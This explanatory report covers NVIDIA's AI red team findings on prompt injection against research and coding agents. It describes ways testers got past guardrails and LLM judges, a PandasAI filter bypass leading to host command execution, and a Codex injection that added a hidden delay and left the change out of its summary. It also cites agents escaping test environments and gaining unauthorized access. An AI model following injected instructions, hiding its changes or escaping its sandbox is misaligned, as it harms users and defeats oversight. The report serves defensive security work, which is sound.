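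If a tester hides malicious instructions in one of AI-Q's documents and the final report is normal, the model may have resisted the instructions, or the search may never have found the document. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers inserted attacks directly into the search results, then scored the first summary, the revised summary and the final report. In other tests, they put the attack in the user's request.

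The researchers wrote 22 scenarios, set in either medical research on cystic fibrosis or a financial analysis of Amazon. The attacker's goals included adding a phishing link, falsifying figures and making the assistant refuse to work. Human testers and Lakera's attack software developed 21 attacks for each scenario, and the researchers ran each attack five times. They measured each of the 2,310 runs at three stages, which produced 6,930 measurements. Scores ranged from 0 for a failed attack to 1 for a complete success.

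Attacks in the user's request stayed about as effective, with an average score of 0.42 at the first stage and 0.44 in the final report. Attacks in the search results weakened from 0.38 to 0.17, probably because the later stages removed text unrelated to the report. A scan of the final output alone would have shown the 0.17 but not the much higher risk at the first stage. Rare successes are also hard to see in the averages, since all but three of the scenarios had at least one attack that worked.

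The indirect attacks skipped the search step, so the score of 0.17 measures the risk only after the assistant has retrieved a malicious text. The overall risk from planting one document would be lower. An LLM judge scored most of the scenarios. On a sample of 99 final reports, its score exactly matched a person's 76.8% of the time, and on average it slightly underestimated the attacks' success.

Ghosh and colleagues then tested defenses in a few scenarios involving irrelevant links and text. In the instructions for the final stage, they told the model not to include such material. This cut the average risk by about half, but at least one attack still succeeded completely in every scenario. They concluded that defenses in the prompt are not enough on their own.

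A separate experiment tested content safety with 2,200 harmful requests, 200 in each of 11 categories. The researchers disguised the requests as scientific research topics. Without added defenses, 24.0% of the attacks succeeded. With extra rules in the prompts and a small guard model, the rate fell to 3.7%. The guard model was Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, so the experiment didn't test NVIDIA's own Aegis classifiers. All of the attacks came through the user's request, so the result doesn't show how well the same defenses would stop instructions hidden in a document.

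NVIDIA released 10,796 traces from the project, each recording the inputs, outputs and intermediate steps of one complete run. They include runs with and without defenses, as well as 400 harmless runs. Other researchers can use them to check the judge's verdicts or study how an attack moves through the assistant, which they couldn't do with only a table of protection rates.

The AI-Q agent follows a fixed sequence of steps and its tools can only search, so the worst outcome in these tests was a harmful or misleading report, possibly with a link that leaks data. The study did not test what happens when an attacker takes control of an agent that can delete files, send money or run code.

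## Why the red team says guardrails do not replace secure architecture

The AI Red Team's main argument about guardrails is that an agent that can run code or send money needs limits that still work after an attacker has taken control of the model. The team expects some attacks to get past any check on a model's inputs and outputs, so it relies mainly on architectural controls, which are limits outside the model on what its output can do. Examples include login requirements, blocks on network connections, and sandboxes, which isolate running code from the rest of the system.

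### Anyone who supplies text can influence the model

The argument starts in NeMo Guardrails' own documentation. The "Golden Rule" in NVIDIA's *Security Guidelines for LLM Integrations* is that developers should think of an LLM as a web browser under the user's complete control and treat everything it writes as untrusted. Before connecting a model to a database, for example, developers should ask whether they would expose the same interface directly to the internet, and rethink the connection if they wouldn't.

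The guidelines recommend putting a small program between the model and each outside system. Suppose a bank's customer gets a chatbot to request another customer's balance. The program holds the database password, which the model never sees, and checks whether the logged-in customer may read that record. It doesn't read the conversation, so it refuses the request regardless of what the customer told the chatbot.

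This works less well against indirect prompt injection. If an outsider emails hidden instructions to an employee, the employee's AI assistant reads them with the employee's permissions, so a permission check passes. Harang therefore counted anyone who can get content into a prompt as an attacker. At Black Hat a year later, Lynch and Harang (2025), in *From Prompts to Pwns*, told developers to assume that prompt injection will happen and that an attacker can use anything the model can see, and never to trust data that untrusted text has influenced.

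### Checks can fail, and refusals can leak

In an example from Harang's 2024 talk, a company has blocked its chatbot from mentioning a secret project, and a user tries to guess the project's name. The bot replies to two incomplete guesses that it can find nothing. When the user enters the full name, the bot refuses to discuss the subject, which confirms that the guess was right.

NVIDIA's security guidelines partly address this kind of leak: when a user lacks permission to see something, the application should answer as though the model had never tried to look it up. But a user may also get around a list of forbidden words by having the text encoded. Harang advised keeping sensitive documents away from the model altogether. He called guardrails "supplementary" and thought they worked best for moderating content and managing conversations with well-meaning users.

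The team found similar problems with defenses that rely on an LLM's judgment. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes what the team found in six months of agent assessments. Most often, the defense was a prompt telling the model to avoid risky behavior, sometimes with a second LLM as a judge. The testers reliably defeated these defenses by pretending to be administrators, escalating their requests gradually over several messages, or hiding the harmful step inside a routine task such as installing a software package.

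The last technique is especially hard for a judge to catch. A coding agent installs packages all the time, so a judge that rejected every installation would make the agent useless. The request looks normal, and the malicious code is in a package that the judge may never have read.

### The worst damage comes from what the model can reach

The team's best-documented example is a flaw in PandasAI, a library that turns questions about data into Python code and runs it. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the team found the flaw while reviewing an internal analytics tool. PandasAI filtered out dangerous operations before running the code, but the team got around the filter by calling functions from libraries that the permitted libraries had imported. This let the team run commands of its choice on the host computer.

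The attack combined several layers, each meant to get past one stage of the application. One layer evaded a guardrail that checked whether the question was on topic, and others manipulated the code-writing steps and escaped the restricted version of Python. Harang had described apparently the same attack, with the same layers, in 2024. Users of that application could see the intermediate results, including the guardrail's, which probably made it easier to work out how to evade the guardrail.

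Fixing the flaw took several attempts. An outside researcher publicly reported an initial problem in April 2023, and NVIDIA reported more in June 2024. The library's maintainers released a fix in July. In November they confirmed that it stopped NVIDIA's original demonstration, but five days later NVIDIA sent them a new one that worked despite the fix. The flaw received its public identifier, CVE-2024-12366, in February 2025.

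The maintainers also added an LLM-based check of the code and an optional sandbox. NVIDIA considered the LLM check open to further bypasses and called sandboxing "the only reliable boundary". A sandbox doesn't stop the attacker from running code, but it limits what the code can reach. Harang's 2024 slides put it this way: "Enjoy your shell. With no external network. For the next 30 seconds." (A shell gives a user command-line access to a computer.)

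The July 2026 report identified four recurring weaknesses in agents:

- **Access:** Some agents held individual users' credentials but answered anyone authorized to use the internal network.
- **Code execution:** Many agents had tools that could run any command. Even a tool that only writes files can lead to code execution if another program later runs one of those files.
- **Network connections:** Without limits on outgoing connections, an attacker could send data out or control the agent's environment directly.
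- **Secrets:** Passwords and access tokens were in files and settings that the agent could read.

When developers had restricted network access, the team had to attack through the agent's chat window, which was slower and less reliable. The team could still often get credentials, because the agent could read them and repeat them in the chat. Restricting the network therefore did not make it safe to leave secrets where the agent could read them.

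NVIDIA described architectural controls as "highly effective" when developers configure and enforce them properly. It did not say how many agents the team had tested or how often each attack worked, so this conclusion is based on the testers' experience. No one has published a comparison of the same agents with guardrails alone and with architectural controls alone.

### The controls the team ranks first

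The July report ranks eight recommendations in rough order of importance. These are the first four:

1. Only specific, logged-in people can use the agent.
2. Commands run in a hardened sandbox, and the agent cannot change the sandbox's settings.
3. The network blocks all outgoing connections except those the task needs.
4. Secrets stay in a separate store, which releases them only to the process that needs them. Where possible, the agent's task uses a temporary credential with few permissions.

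The next three restrict where packages come from, which tools the agent has and where it can store files. The last is to use recent models, particularly as judges. The list includes no other guardrails.

The team had explained in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) why it wants the operating system to enforce such limits. An application can inspect a command before it starts but cannot see what other programs the command then launches, so an attacker can use an approved tool to start a forbidden one. Operating system restrictions cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

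### Why the team still recommends guardrails

At the toolkit's 2023 launch, NVIDIA promised that security guardrails would "prevent" malicious code from running, but the toolkit's own security guidelines described the example guardrails as "not perfect". The red team's later findings support the more cautious guidelines. A guardrail may stop a particular piece of malicious code, but the PandasAI case shows why developers shouldn't rely on it to stop all malicious code.

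Yet the same November 2025 NVIDIA article on PandasAI recommends adding NeMo Guardrails to filter dangerous code from a model's output. Lynch and Harang also advised developers to put guardrails on inputs and outputs. The team considers filters an extra layer that reduces opportunistic attacks, while the sandbox limits the damage from a determined attacker who gets through.

The difference between a filter and a sandbox matters more when an attacker can try repeatedly. If a filter misses 2% of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The chance may be higher if the attacker learns from each refusal, or lower if the company locks accounts after a few suspicious messages. A sandbox with no network connection blocks every attempt to send data out, unless the attacker finds a flaw in the sandbox.

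The July report contains some evidence that the layers reinforce each other. When network limits forced the testers to work through the chat, they lost time getting past output filters and restarting sessions after the agent began refusing requests. With an open network, they could have avoided much of this by connecting directly to the agent's environment.

The team recommended guardrails again in April 2026, after an attack on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how a malicious software package planted a file of instructions that Codex trusted. Codex then added an unwanted five-minute delay to a program and left the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that the attack added little risk because the attacker already needed a malicious package in the project, and NVIDIA called that "a fair assessment".

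The last of the team's five suggestions was to test models with garak and filter their inputs and outputs with NeMo Guardrails. The team did not report whether either tool would have caught the attack. Its first suggestion was to have security-focused AI agents review code changes. That fits poorly with the finding that a comment in the code could influence the model writing the summary, because an AI reviewer would read the same comment. The team also recommended pinning packages to exact versions and protecting instruction files, measures that do not depend on a model's judgment.

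### Which guardrails the criticism covers

The July 2026 criticism is about prompt-based guardrails and LLM judges. It does not mention NeMo Guardrails, but it clearly applies to the toolkit's self-check rails, which are LLM judges. The Aegis classifiers and the jailbreak detector work differently, but they also make statistical judgments that can be wrong.

Some of the toolkit's other rails are fixed code, so persuasive prompts don't work on them. But the team got around PandasAI's filter, which was also code.

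A rail that checks permissions can work without detecting an attack. For example, a developer could write an execution rail that allows payments only to accounts the customer has already approved. It would block a payment to any other account, whether or not a prompt injection had caused the request. This rail would serve as an architectural control, provided that every payment had to pass through it. If the agent could also run commands, it might reach the payment system without going through the rail.

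### Whether better models change the argument

The team acknowledges that the newest models are harder to manipulate, but it wrote in July 2026 that people with enough time and expertise could still subvert "nearly all of them". It gave no success rates by model, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Making attacks harder could matter much more for a shop's chatbot than for an agent with access to a company's source code.

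An agent can also cause harm without an outside attacker. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* (August 2026) cites reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute of advanced agents going beyond their intended limits. Some found an unexpected route from a test environment to the internet, and some gained unauthorized access to other companies' systems. These agents were running with reduced safeguards. NVIDIA attributed their behavior to a combination of tools, time and ambiguous instructions.

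These cases strengthen the argument for limits outside the model, but they also show that such limits can fail, because some of the agents were in environments designed to contain them. A more capable model may be better at both resisting an attacker's instructions and finding a flaw in its sandbox.

### What strict limits cost

Architectural controls can remove the feature that made an application useful. For example, an assistant that summarizes the day's email has to read messages from strangers. In October 2025 NVIDIA acknowledged that this makes it hard to restrict who can add text to such a system. It suggested letting users exclude outside email or search it separately. Users who exclude it will miss messages from customers and suppliers.

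Developers can still limit what a hijacked assistant does. For instance, if the application loads images only from approved sites, a malicious message cannot use an image to send the user's data elsewhere. But this doesn't stop the assistant from producing a false summary. Lynch and Harang advised accepting some risk of misinformation, adding citations and educating users. NVIDIA also suggested checking whether retrieved documents are relevant to the question. Such a check may be worth having even if it often fails, because a sandbox can't detect a false summary.

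For coding agents, the main drawback is interruption. The January guidance warns that developers who must approve every unusual action may start approving requests without reading them. The team recommends allowing routine work inside the agent's own workspace, blocking the most dangerous actions outright and asking about the rest. It also recommends full virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems. They add some overhead, although NVIDIA says it is often modest compared with that of the LLM calls. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also lists usability and user friction among the tradeoffs of agent security.

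### OpenShell and the Secure Agent Workspace

In March 2026 NVIDIA released OpenShell, open-source software that runs agents inside sandboxes. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can run in it without changes. OpenShell enforces its rules outside the agent's process, so an agent that an attacker has taken over should not be able to switch them off.

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug and reads a planted instruction to upload the company's source code. The agent may follow the instruction and try to connect to the attacker's server. OpenShell checks the connection against a written policy and blocks it because the server is not on the approved list. OpenShell can do this without detecting the prompt injection or determining why the agent tried to connect.

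According to NVIDIA's documentation, OpenShell also controls which files the agent can use, which system operations it can perform and which AI models it can contact. The file and process rules stay fixed once the sandbox starts, but administrators can change the network and model rules during a run. When a rule blocks the agent, the agent can propose a change for a person to approve. This could bring back the problem of careless approvals. If an approved change stays in force, it may also conflict with the red team's January guidance to require a new decision for each potentially dangerous action.

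By October 2026, the design had four main parts (NVIDIA, 2026). A gateway manages the sandboxes and their policies. The sandbox contains the agent, and a separate supervisor checks the agent's outgoing requests and handles its credentials. A policy prover uses formal verification to prove mathematically that a policy grants no more than the organization's maximum permissions. The proof does not help if the organization set that maximum too high. NVIDIA also offers Sentry, which monitors agents from a separate processor but requires NVIDIA's BlueField-4 hardware.

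OpenShell is one component of the Secure Agent Workspace, a broader design for companies described in NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories*. Each employee gets a virtual machine for running agents, and their laptop only displays the work. The company first sets up logins, network restrictions, central logs and human approval for actions that change other systems, then adds OpenShell and a credential proxy inside the virtual machine.

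NVIDIA's *What Is Secure Agent Workspace?* adds a signed record for each job. The record lists the employee responsible, the task, the permitted tools and data, the time limit and whether a person must review changes. The system checks the record at every tool call, and the employee can revoke it. An agent allowed to read bug reports for an afternoon would not automatically keep that permission the next day.

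The two designs address all four weaknesses from the July report:

| Weakness | Limit in NVIDIA's designs |
|---|---|
| Too many people can use the agent | Company login and a separate virtual machine for each employee |
| The agent can run any command | A sandbox that restricts files and system operations |
| The agent can connect to any server | A network that blocks everything except approved destinations |
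| The agent can read secrets | A proxy that uses credentials without showing them to the agent |

### The red team's part in these designs

This close match does not establish that the red team shaped the designs. The July report recommends OpenShell as one possible sandbox, alongside Docker and virtual machines, and refers readers to the Secure Agent Workspace. But neither NVIDIA's launch post for OpenShell nor its setup guide for the workspace mentions the team. *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* credits "AI safety and security teams at NVIDIA" without naming them.

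The people publicly associated with the designs come from elsewhere in the company. According to the NVIDIA profiles *John Myers*, *Johnny Greco* and *Jon Fernandez*, Myers leads OpenShell's engineering and joined in March 2025, when NVIDIA acquired Gretel, which he had co-founded; Greco heads OpenShell Research; and Fernandez is a director focused on secure agent workspaces. None of them is among the ten AI Red Team members Lynch and Harang listed in August 2025.

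That list does include Leon Derczynski, Erick Galinkin and Martin Sablotny, so the red team has a clearer connection to garak and the jailbreak detector than to OpenShell. The red team may have advised the OpenShell developers privately, but the developers could also have reached the same design independently, because the team's published guidance draws on much older security principles, such as giving each program only the permissions it needs.

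### What OpenShell lets through

The limits OpenShell enforces depend on its policy, and an approved connection can still carry a harmful request. Trend Micro, a security company, gives the example of one agent sending instructions to a billing system through another piece of software. If the policy permits the connection, OpenShell lets the request through without analyzing its meaning. Trend Micro also warns that false information in an agent's memory could influence its decisions weeks later.

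Futurum Group's *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* supports enforcement outside the agent, but argues that companies relying only on NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package built around OpenShell, will be "underprotected". NVIDIA acknowledges that policies can be wrong and that an agent can misuse a service it has permission to use.

Trend Micro also recommends checking what each tool call would do before it runs. For a payment, the check could be a simple rule about the amount and the recipient. Checking many other requests, such as a change to a contract, requires some understanding of the text. If an LLM does this checking, an attacker can try to manipulate that LLM as well.
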